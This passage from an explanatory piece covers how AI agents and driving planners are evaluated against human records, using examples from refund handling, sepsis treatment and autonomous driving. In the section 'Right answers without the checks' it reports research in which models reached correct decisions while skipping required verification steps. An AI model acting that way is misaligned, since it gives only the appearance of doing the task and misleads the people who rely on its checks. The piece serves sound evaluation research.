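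Problems start as soon as the virtual car and the real car separate. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 72 km/h) and the software brakes the virtual car at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the virtual car slows to 14 metres per second and falls 6 metres behind the real one. If neither car changes speed again, the gap grows to 18 metres after two more seconds.

The sensors are still on the real car, so a pedestrian they detect 30 metres ahead is 48 metres ahead of the virtual car. The software needs the corrected distance, and it should receive only what the virtual car could have detected from its own position. The correction is mostly geometry, except where a truck hides something from one position but not the other.

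The traffic behind is harder to handle. If another driver is 15 metres behind the real car, his recorded path now runs through the virtual car, and a program that took the recording literally would report a rear-end collision. In reality he would probably have seen brake lights and slowed down. The evaluator can replace his recorded movement with a model of how drivers react, but then the result depends on that model. Or the evaluator can stop the comparison after a few seconds and put the virtual car back at the real car's position, which keeps the error small but misses any consequence that takes longer to develop. Waymo faces the same choice when it simulates recorded drives.

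Short comparisons suit emergency braking, where everything important happens within a few seconds. They are a poor test for errors that take longer to play out, such as taking the wrong exit or blocking a junction for a minute. The refund agent has a similar problem with the photo that the staff never requested, although a customer's answer can't be worked out from physics the way a car's position can.

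Tesla's letters and Karpathy's descriptions of the fleet don't mention a virtual car of this kind. Tesla would need at least something like it to count the accidents Autopilot would have caused, as Musk described in 2016.

### The driverless service

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In early 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, said that the service was operating there with no safety driver and that Tesla aimed to extend it to the whole fleet. Removing the driver in one small area first resembles a canary release more than the plan of October 2016, in which Tesla would have collected data silently from every car before allowing the software to act.

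Customers' cars had not reached that stage. The software that Tesla submitted for European approval in 2026 still required an attentive driver, after owners around the world had used it for more than 10.5 billion kilometres. Those kilometres show how the system performs with someone ready to correct it. A mistake that an owner would have caught can become a collision in an Austin robotaxi, so the robotaxis' crash record is better evidence about driverless operation than the supervised mileage or the shadow mode that was supposed to come first.

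## Comparing the agent's choices with human decisions

The refund shop has an easier comparison to make than Tesla. Each request ends in one of two decisions, staff record theirs, and the log contains the agent's. After 1,000 requests in hidden shadow mode, the shop can sort them into four groups:

| | Staff approved | Staff refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would approve | 670 | 40 | 710 |
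| Agent would refuse | 30 | 260 | 290 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The agent and the staff agree on 670 + 260 = 930 requests, so the agreement rate is 93%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some of that agreement would occur even if the agent never read the requests. Staff approve 70% of them, so an agent that approved everything would match staff 70% of the time. In a shop whose staff approve 95% of requests, the same approve-everything agent would match staff 95% of the time and appear better than the agent being tested.

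Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that would occur if both sides kept their approval rates but decided at random. Both would approve 0.70 × 0.71 = 49.7% of requests and both would refuse 0.30 × 0.29 = 8.7%, so they would agree on 58.4% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the agent covers:

κ = (0.930 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) ≈ 0.83

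A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the agent that approves everything gets 0.

Kappa also depends on how common refusals are. If the staff and the agent each approved 95% of 1,000 requests and disagreed on 70, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa only 0.26. That low figure is informative because the agent would have refused only 15 of the 50 requests that staff refused. The shop should report all four counts so that readers can calculate either measure.

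Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether the agent's decisions were right. An agent that copied every staff decision, including the mistakes, would have an agreement rate of 100% and a kappa of 1.

### What expert review adds

The shop can ask people who know the refund policy well to review the cases. Suppose they look at all 70 disagreements and find that the staff were right in 35, the agent was right in 25, and either decision was acceptable in 10. They also check a random 100 of the 930 agreements and find two in which both sides were wrong.

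Two in 100 suggests about 18.6 shared mistakes among the 930 agreements. Each side's errors are these shared mistakes plus the disagreements in which the other side was right:

- Agent: 35 + 18.6 = 53.6 errors, or about 5.4%
- Staff: 25 + 18.6 = 43.6 errors, or about 4.4%

The agreement rate alone doesn't give the error rate of either the agent or the staff. Mistakes they share raise both rates equally, so only the 70 disagreements can make the rates differ, by at most 7 percentage points. Agreement of 93% could mean that the agent made no errors and the staff were wrong 7% of the time, or the reverse. It could also mean that the refund policy had changed, nobody had told the staff or updated the agent, and both were wrong on 200 of the requests they agreed on.

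A busy shop is likely to skip checking the cases where the agent and the staff agreed, because there is no dispute to resolve. Without that check, the error rates would appear to be 3.5% for the agent and 2.5% for the staff. The check also produces the least certain estimate, because two mistakes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which would put the agent's overall error rate between 3.7% and 10%. The gap between the agent and the staff doesn't depend on that sample, but it comes from only 60 disagreements, in which the agent was wrong 35 times and the staff 25 times. A fair coin tossed 60 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the review hasn't shown that the staff are better.

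The kinds of error matter as well. Suppose the experts' verdicts divide like this:

| | Staff right | Agent right | Either acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent would approve (40) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the staff approved (30) | 10 | 15 | 5 |

In these disagreements, the agent made 25 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals, while the staff made 15 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals. The agent's ten extra errors are all wrong approvals, which at $40 each would cost the shop $400 per 1,000 requests. A manager might accept that in exchange for faster answers, but ten extra wrong refusals would be harder to accept because of the legal risk.

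The experts should not know which decision came from the agent, and the shop should mix agreements with disagreements so they can't tell which cases are in dispute. They also need to see each case as it stood when the agent decided.

### How consistent the staff are

The staff's errors limit how high the agreement rate can sensibly go. An agent that made no mistakes would disagree with the staff on the 44 or so requests they got wrong, so it could match them on at most about 95.6% of requests. If the shop followed *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* and set an agreement target of, say, 98%, only an agent that repeated some of the staff's mistakes could pass.

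Human decisions also vary for no good reason. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge decides differently from day to day. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial, and concluded from it that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. Mullainathan is also an author of that paper, so it isn't independent support for his claim.

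Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, reports that 20 large South Korean hospitals differed substantially in the drugs they prescribed at discharge to patients with the same subtype of stroke. An agent's rate of agreement with the doctors would therefore depend on which hospital tested it. Some of the variation may be reasonable, since the guidelines leave much of the choice to the doctor.

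The shop can measure how much its own decisions vary by having two staff members decide the same 200 requests separately. If they agree on 92%, the agent's 93% is about what the shop could expect from a new colleague. If they agree on 99%, the staff have a consistent practice that the agent doesn't always follow. The shop can also run the agent several times on each request to see how often its decision changes.

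### Right answers without the checks

An agent can reach the same decision as the staff without doing the work that should lead to it. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on written business procedures with simulated tools. In one procedure, "know your business", the agent must verify a business before making a decision. When the models received the whole procedure in their instructions, 31 to 49% of their correct answers came from runs in which they called fewer than half of the expected tools.

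This procedure was an extreme case. Across the 12 procedures the researchers pooled, the agent answered correctly without making the required checks in 2.1 to 4.5% of all runs. The measure is also crude, since it records which tools the agent called but not whether it used the results.

When the researchers rewrote the procedures for one of the models, DeepSeek V3.2, with exact tool names and decision thresholds, its share of correct answers rose from 61% to 83%. But the share of those correct answers for which the model skipped the checks also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters suggest that the more precise text let the model infer the answer without looking anything up.

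Software that releases one step of the procedure at a time reduced the skipping to 0.2–0.3% of runs. Part of that improvement is built in, because the software holds back the next step until the agent reports that it has finished the current one. But the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, partly because they could no longer look ahead to later steps.

In the refund shop, most customers who send a photo of a broken lamp are probably telling the truth. An agent could approve these requests from the photo alone, without opening the order, and match the staff nearly every time. But it would also refund a customer who had already received a replacement. Such customers are rare, so these mistakes would barely lower the agreement rate.

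The log can show whether the agent skipped a check if it records every read action. Suppose the agent never looked up the order in 60 of the 670 shared approvals. The shop should count those cases separately, which leaves 870 agreements with the checks done, or 87%. Staff skip checks too, sometimes because they remember the customer, so the shop should look at how its staff work before holding the agent to a stricter standard.

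### Refused requests have no outcome

Experts can judge whether a decision followed the policy, but they can't always tell whether a customer was lying. Sometimes the shop finds out later, for example when the same photo arrives with another person's claim. It learns this only about refunds it paid, so when staff refuse a request, nobody finds out whether the customer would have abused an approval.

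In the selective labels problem, a human decision determines which cases get a known outcome, or label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term. Bail is a standard example. A defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date or commit a new crime, so the records can't show what would have happened if the judge had released him. The judge also saw things that the records leave out, such as the defendant's behaviour in the courtroom.

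D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made small loans when he was a graduate student. If a loan officer had approved a loan and the model predicted a default, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. If the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, he had no repayment record to check because the loan was never made.

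The refund shop can at least calculate a range for how many abused refunds the agent would have paid. Suppose that 18 of the 700 refunds the staff paid turn out to be abuse. Six of these are among the 30 that the agent would have refused, and it would have approved the other 12. It would also have paid 40 requests that the staff refused, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been abuse. The agent would therefore have paid between 12 and 52 abused refunds, compared with 18 for the staff. The width of that range is the number of requests that the staff refused and the agent would approve, so it shrinks as the two agree more often.

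This calculation covers only the harm from paying. D'Amour's loan example treats the result of a refusal as known, which is reasonable for a loan that was never made. But a shop can lose a customer by refusing a refund, so the results of refusing the 30 requests that only the agent would refuse are also unknown.

### Comparing lenient and strict staff

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, which they call contraction, uses the fact that some people approve more than others. In the refund shop it would work like this:

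1. The shop finds its most lenient staff member, who approved 90 of her 100 requests. Nine of those refunds were abused.
2. The agent ranks the 90 by risk, and the shop treats the 20 riskiest as refused. That leaves 70 approvals.
3. The shop counts the abuse among the 70. If six of the nine abused refunds were among the 20, three remain.
4. The shop compares this with a stricter colleague who approved 70 of his own 100 requests, of which five were abused.

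At the same approval rate, three abused refunds are better than five. The agent only removed approvals whose outcomes the shop already knew, so nobody had to guess what would have happened after a refusal.

The method works only if requests are assigned to staff more or less at random. If the stricter colleague handles the suspicious claims, his five cases of abuse may be a good result. The method also can't test an agent that would approve more than 90% of requests, because even the most lenient person approved no more than that, and refused requests have no outcomes to check. The ten requests she refused stay refused in the calculation, so if she turned them down because of something the agent can't see, the agent gets credit for her judgment.

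Later researchers have treated contraction as a rough heuristic and looked for sounder methods. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers as a natural experiment, as economists have done with the assignment of judges. It also describes an earlier proposal to fill in missing outcomes by assuming that a case was bad if several people consistently rejected it. For the shop, this would mean assuming that the staff never share a mistake, but the expert review has already shown that they do.

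*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes an experiment in which people make every decision but see the AI's recommendation in a random half of the cases. Both halves should contain about the same number of honest requests, so if staff who see the recommendations approve more honest requests, they must be refusing fewer of them.

Suppose that without advice, staff approve 350 of 500 requests, and 10 of those turn out to be abuse. With advice, they approve 365 of 500, and 11 are abuse. Refunds to honest customers rise from 340 to 354, so staff wrongly refuse 14 fewer people, while the shop pays for one more abused refund. If the shop considers a wrong refusal half as bad as an abused refund, the advice saves the equivalent of 14 × 0.5 − 1 = 6 abused refunds. The shop can calculate this without knowing which refused customers were honest.

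This experiment is a form of advisory mode, so it measures how well staff do with the agent's help. For the agent acting alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range, like the one from 12 to 52, though combining the two halves narrows it. D'Amour adds that the method assumes an outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it. A customer may react differently to a refusal from software than to the same refusal from a person.

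### Estimating what the agent's choices are worth

The shop may also want a single estimate of how things would have gone if the agent had made the decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one decision-maker's choices and their outcomes to estimate how another would have done. "Policy" here means a way of choosing, such as the agent's or the staff's, not the shop's refund policy.

For example, a shop might have 100 borderline requests in which the claim is plausible but the photo is unclear. Staff refused 20 and approved 80, while the agent would refuse all 100. The shop records a request as having ended well if, within 90 days, there was no dispute, no discovered abuse and no sign that the customer had left. Of the 20 refusals, 14 ended well.

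The standard formula for a single decision is:

V = (1/n) Σ 1[agent's choice = human's choice] · outcome / p(human's choice | case)

Here n is the number of cases. The term in square brackets is 1 when the agent and the staff member made the same choice and 0 otherwise, so cases in which they differ drop out. The outcome is 1 if the case ended well and 0 if it didn't. The last term, p, is the probability that staff make the choice they made in a case of this kind. Staff refuse 20 of 100 borderline requests, so p is 0.2 and each matching case counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. The estimate is:

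V = (1/100) × 14 × 5 = 0.70

Each refused request represents itself and four similar ones that staff approved. The estimate would be right on average if staff had chosen the 20 at random.

The same formula can estimate the value of the opposite choice, approving everything. If 60 of the 80 approvals ended well, the estimate is (1/100) × 60 / 0.8 = 0.75. That looks slightly better than the agent's 0.70, but the agent's figure comes from only 20 cases, and a result of 14 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%.

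When cases have different weights, even the number of matching cases overstates the evidence. Suppose staff refuse half of one kind of request and a tenth of another, and the matching cases are ten of the first kind, with a weight of 2 each, and one of the second, with a weight of 10. The usual measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 30² / 140, or about 6.4. The eleven cases provide about as much information as six equally weighted ones, because a single case makes up a third of the total weight.

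### Hidden reasons and missing overlap

The estimate of 0.70 is wrong if staff had reasons for their decisions that the records don't contain. Suppose the 20 customers they refused had phoned and more or less admitted to dropping the lamp. They took the refusal calmly, so 14 of the 20 cases ended well. The other 80 customers were honest, and only 32 of them would have accepted a refusal without disputing it or leaving. If the agent refused all 100, 14 + 32 = 46 cases would end well, and the true value would be 0.46.

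The shop couldn't detect the error from its data, because the calls aren't in the records and so the two groups look the same. Collecting more cases wouldn't help, because the estimate would become more precise but still be wrong. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that statistics alone can't confirm that the data include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Someone who knows the work has to judge that, so the shop would have to ask its staff how they decide.

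An alternative is to calculate a range for an algorithm's performance instead of a single number. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) do this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* to allow for hidden factors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only partial answers when a person saw more than the algorithm did. To get exact answers, it assumes that no hidden factor mattered and that people sometimes made each choice.

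That last assumption is overlap, the condition that people sometimes made the choice the agent would make in the same kind of case. If staff always refund a lamp that gave someone an electric shock, an agent that would refuse these requests has no matching cases, and the formula can't estimate how bad the results would be. Very little overlap is almost as bad. If staff refused two of 100 such requests, each refusal has a weight of 50, and the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

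The refund shop can create overlap deliberately. When staff refuse a request that the agent would approve, the software could pay the refund anyway in a random half of cases. The shop would then pay about 20 of the 40 disputed requests, at a cost of about $800, and learn how many of them were abused. Hidden reasons, such as something the customer said on the phone, couldn't distort the result because the choice would be random. Courts and hospitals can't decide serious cases that way, so they depend much more on the records they already have.

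### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such an estimate concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ damage caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best combination. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a program on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. The program sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 dose combinations.

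The program never treated anyone, so the team estimated its value from what doctors had done in 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They used a version of the formula above that divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases. On a scale from −100 to +100, with survival at the top, the doctors' median score was 56.9 and the program's was 84.5. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's recommendations.

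Gottesman and colleagues had examined this kind of evidence five months earlier, on sepsis patients from the database that Komorowski's team also used for training. Their group included Komorowski and two of his co-authors. Of the 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy would have chosen. These patients also stayed in intensive care for a much shorter time than usual. A single mismatch excludes a patient, and a patient could have up to 20 treatment decisions, so the comparison loses cases much faster than it does with a single refund. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

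One of their estimates also ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment, and doctors withhold these treatments mostly from people who are less ill. The patients' condition therefore biased this estimate in the same way that the customers' admissions biased the phone call comparison.

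The comparison of doses has a similar flaw. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the actual one, and found the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends low doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is therefore weak evidence that its doses were better.

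In February 2019, Jeter and several co-authors (2019) criticised the study in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, partly because a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy used only the healthiest patients, and argued that this couldn't explain their own result because their program recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

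Their objections to Jeter's attempt to reproduce the work were sound. It used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, which left out every case in which the doctor's hardest decision was whether to start. Their defence of the estimate is less convincing. The program's policy clearly wasn't equivalent to never giving drugs, but that doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match it were as ill as the others. A high score from the method is also poor evidence for any policy if the method can rank an absurd one above the doctors.

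The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended treatment, which the team presented as a sign of caution. In the other 237 states the share was 5% or less, so a matching decision there would have a weight of at least 20. The team conceded that "when the two policies differ, little inference can be drawn", and that the system was far from ready for use on patients. The paper may still have pointed toward better treatment, but the records weren't enough to confirm it.

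In sepsis research, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation on the grounds that an agent that always withheld treatment from critical patients could get a very high score. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a related criticism of how such programs learn. The usual treatments for severely ill patients have poor results because the patients are so ill, while a rare treatment may have a high estimated value based on a few lucky cases, so the program learns to recommend the rare one.

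Rhee's study of 44,894 stroke patients shows that the choice of outcome can mislead as well. It compares six combinations of drugs to prevent further clots. Matching would have left an effective sample of about 94 patients, so Rhee instead used a method that fits a model of the outcomes. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by a small, barely statistically significant margin (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days made the result look much stronger (p = 0.0002), and the stronger result passed a standard check for hidden factors.

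The outcome was mainly the patient's disability after three months, and the patient's condition on arrival predicted about 70% of the variation in that score. When Rhee subtracted the predictable part from both the disability score and the penalty, the gain shrank to about a quarter of the stronger result and was no longer significant (p = 0.291). The study is a preprint based on one country's registry, and the subtraction may also remove a little of the real treatment effect.

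The refund shop could make the same mistake if it counted a request as ending well whenever the customer ordered again within 90 days. Loyal customers order again whatever the shop decides, and staff probably approve more of their requests. An agent that mostly approved loyal customers would score well because of their loyalty. The shop could partly correct for this by predicting from each customer's history how likely they were to order again, and counting only the difference between that prediction and what the customer did.

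## When the agent's own actions would have changed what came next

The comparisons with staff so far covered one decision per request, but some requests take several steps. Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived with a broken leg. The agent would offer to send a new leg, but the staff member asks for a photo first. In the log, the customer then replies with a photo, so the agent never has to handle a reply to its own offer.

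The staff's action replaces the agent's at every step, so the effect grows with the length of the task.

### How small differences add up

Suppose each task takes 20 steps and the agent picks the same action as the staff 95% of the time. If a difference is equally likely at every step, the chance that the agent matches the staff throughout a task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of tasks, the log after the first difference describes situations the agent would not have been in.

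| Agreement per step | On the same path after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Leaving the staff's path may be harmless, for example if the agent checks the courier's record before the order instead of after it. The harm from a mistake depends on whether it spreads to later steps. Suppose all the differences are mistakes. If each one affects only its own step, the agent gets an average of one step wrong per 20-step task. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the chance that step *t* is right is 0.95 to the power *t*, and adding up the 20 steps gives an average of 7.8 wrong ones. A shadow log would show an average of one mistake per task in both cases, because mistakes don't carry over to later steps in shadow mode.

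An agent that learned from human records may also do worse once it acts differently from the staff, because those records contain few examples of the situations its own mistakes create. Engineers call this compounding error.

### Old records run out quickly

Off-policy evaluation can handle several steps in principle. The formula for a single decision becomes a product over all the steps:

V = (1/n) Σ outcome · Π 1[agent's choice at step t = human's choice at step t] / p(human's choice at step t | history)

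A single mismatch makes the product zero, so a record counts only if the staff did what the agent would have done at every step. At 95% agreement per step, the shop could still use 36% of its 20-step records. In work that leaves staff more freedom, agreement might fall to 80%. The shop could then use about 12 records out of 1,000, each with a weight of 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87. If nine of the 12 ended well, the estimate would be about 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The sepsis researchers had the same shortage of matching records.

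The 12 records are also likely to be the simplest requests, which left little to disagree about. The weights correct for this only if the shop knows how likely the staff were to take each action in each kind of case.

The shop could evaluate only the first five steps of each case. A third of the records still match at that point, each with a weight of about 3. That is enough to judge how the agent opens a case, but the shop would have to guess how the agent would finish it.

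### Early driving tests

Driving researchers met this problem early because a car's software makes decisions many times a second. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. The models learned from up to 80 hours of driving by an automated expert and differed in training data, network size and training method. The open-loop score measured how each model's steering compared with the expert's on recorded drives. For the closed-loop score, each model drove 25 routes among other cars and pedestrians.

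Among the half of the models with the lowest steering error, the correlation between steering error and the share of routes completed was only 0.39 (1 would be perfect) in a town and weather that the training data didn't include. Two models had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its routes and the other crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake is brief, so it hardly changes the average error over thousands of images.

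The researchers improved the prediction by changing the test recordings. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they included drives with artificial steering errors that the expert had to correct, and to 0.77 when they also added images from two side cameras, which roughly show the view from a car pointing off course. The refund shop could similarly write case histories that contain typical agent mistakes, such as a refund sent twice, and check whether the agent notices and repairs them. Its ordinary log has few such cases because staff rarely make these mistakes.

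Five years later, two teams showed that a planner can get a good open-loop score with very little information. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that they called "an impractical toy". It used only the car's own recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to go left, right or straight, and had no information about the road or other traffic. They tested it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. Its planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Its plans collided slightly more often, in 0.19% of cases compared with 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

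Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. When they gave blank images to a camera-based planner that knew the car's speed, its plans became only slightly worse. They also counted how often plans crossed the edge of the road, which the standard scores had not measured, and the planner without cameras did worse than UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner.

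The car's past motion is informative because a human driver produced it. If he has already begun to slow down and turn, a planner can continue the curve without seeing the junction. The same can happen in a shadow trial where the agent continues from the staff's actions. If the history shows that a staff member has asked for the customer's bank details, almost any agent will guess that the next step is to pay the customer. High agreement on the later steps may therefore show only that the agent can continue what the staff started.

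### When the two tests rank planners differently

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). *NuPlan* (2021) defines one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. In one closed-loop test the other cars repeat their recorded paths, and in the other they react to the tested car. Scores run from 0 to 100.

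| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others repeat recorded paths | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open: learned, sees only its lane's centre line and its own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver: learned, sees the map and traffic | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN: learned, sees the scene as an image | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM: simple rules for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
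| PDM-Closed: rules that simulate 15 plans and pick the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of the plan | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open, the planner that scored best on recorded drives, was among the worst when it was in control. In one scenario, the rule-based planner IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and lost points in the open-loop test, although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open planned to follow the human's lane, but once it was in control, its small errors accumulated and it eventually left the road.

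PDM-Hybrid scores well on both tests because the simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each plan, and the learned correction changes only what comes after that. Adding the correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 while the car drove exactly as before, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen a large improvement.

The closed-loop scores also have a weakness, because they depend on the simulated traffic. Dauner and colleagues point out that cars repeating a recording are too aggressive because they ignore the tested car, while cars that react to it are too passive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also reports that IDM did best in closed loop, but warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting cars follow similar rules. That similarity can't fully explain the result, since IDM did almost as well against cars that only repeated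 their recordings.

### Driving tests in 2026

Open-loop tests have improved since then. NAVSIM, now the main one, simulates the next four seconds of a plan and checks for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 routes in CARLA. The two tests ranked the planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Across seven planners, the paper found no significant correlation between closed-loop scores and the older open-loop measure, distance from the human's path.

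Even so, a planner called SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but only fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small biases can compound. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. The comparison covers only eight planners, which differ in sensors and training data, and a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs.

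*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap for a single manoeuvre, turning. It tested six published models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and 86 to 95% of their plans succeeded on NAVSIM's own turns. But when the six models had to drive the simulated turns themselves, they completed 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. Between 88 and 100% of the replayed human drives passed.

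Like a shadow trial, NAVSIM tests only situations that a human driver reached. In those situations, the models usually planned the turn correctly. One model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3% of images taken from the human's positions inside junctions. When the model continued from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, which made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. They also corrected each plan for the car's small error in direction, typically less than 2 degrees, and 36 of 71 failed turns then succeeded. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed three. This is strong evidence that small uncorrected errors caused many of the failures.

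Their training results support this. They trained a lane-keeping model on human drives, which raised its success on one simulator's turns from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive in simulation and trained it on examples of getting back on course from the positions it reached, which raised the figure to 76%. Without those examples, its success fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on all three simulators. A shop could do something similar by letting the agent work through simulated cases and having experienced staff write what it should do next from wherever it ends up.

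A closed-loop result can also depend on the simulator and on the software that turns plans into steering. Five of the seven models in the comparison each had a simulator that their developers had used for training or reporting results. On average, these models completed 64% of the turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two simulators. Replacing the steering software halved one model's successes on one of the simulators.

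Researchers now mostly treat open-loop scores as partial evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls them "auxiliary indicators", and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that closed-loop tests are limited to simulation for safety reasons, at least for the research models it discusses. The refund shop can run a small canary release instead, because the worst likely mistake would cost $40 or annoy a customer.

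### Web agents on saved and live pages

Developers test web agents, which complete tasks by clicking and typing on websites, in the same two ways. They can save every page a person visited while booking a flight, for example, then show the agent each page along with the person's earlier clicks and check whether it picks the person's next click. Or they can let the agent work on the live site and check whether it books the right flight.

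The saved pages can make an agent look worse than it is, because there are usually several good ways to complete a task. If the person filtered by price and then by departure time, an agent that filters in the opposite order is marked wrong on two steps, even though it finds the same flight. The saved pages can also make an agent look better than it is. If it picks the wrong date, the next saved page still shows the right one, so the mistake doesn't affect later steps.

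These errors can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A matches the person at 85% of steps, makes a harmless different choice at 13%, and makes a mistake that ruins the task at 2%. Agent B matches at 95% of steps, but all its mismatches ruin the task. On ten-step tasks, A matches the whole recording 20% of the time and B 60%. On the live site, A would succeed in 82% of tasks (0.98¹⁰) and B in 60%.

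Live results also differ from results on saved pages because flights sell out, pages change and pop-ups appear. On a live site, an agent may notice a wrong click and go back, but a test on saved pages can't give credit for that. A live test needs a barrier to stop the agent before the final payment, and two agents tested a week apart may face different pages. Saved pages are useful for finding the steps where an agent goes wrong, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two agents with similar scores.

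### Waymo's simulation of what the takeover prevented

Instead of discarding a record at the first difference, developers can simulate what would have followed. Waymo has done this for the moments when a trained operator took over from its self-driving software. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data to work out how the car would have moved.
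2. It checks whether the simulated car overlaps at any point with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movement, because a real driver would have reacted to the simulated car. The model includes a reaction time and limits on braking and steering.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how severe the collision would have been.

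Step 3 deals with the problem that recorded traffic also caused for the virtual car.

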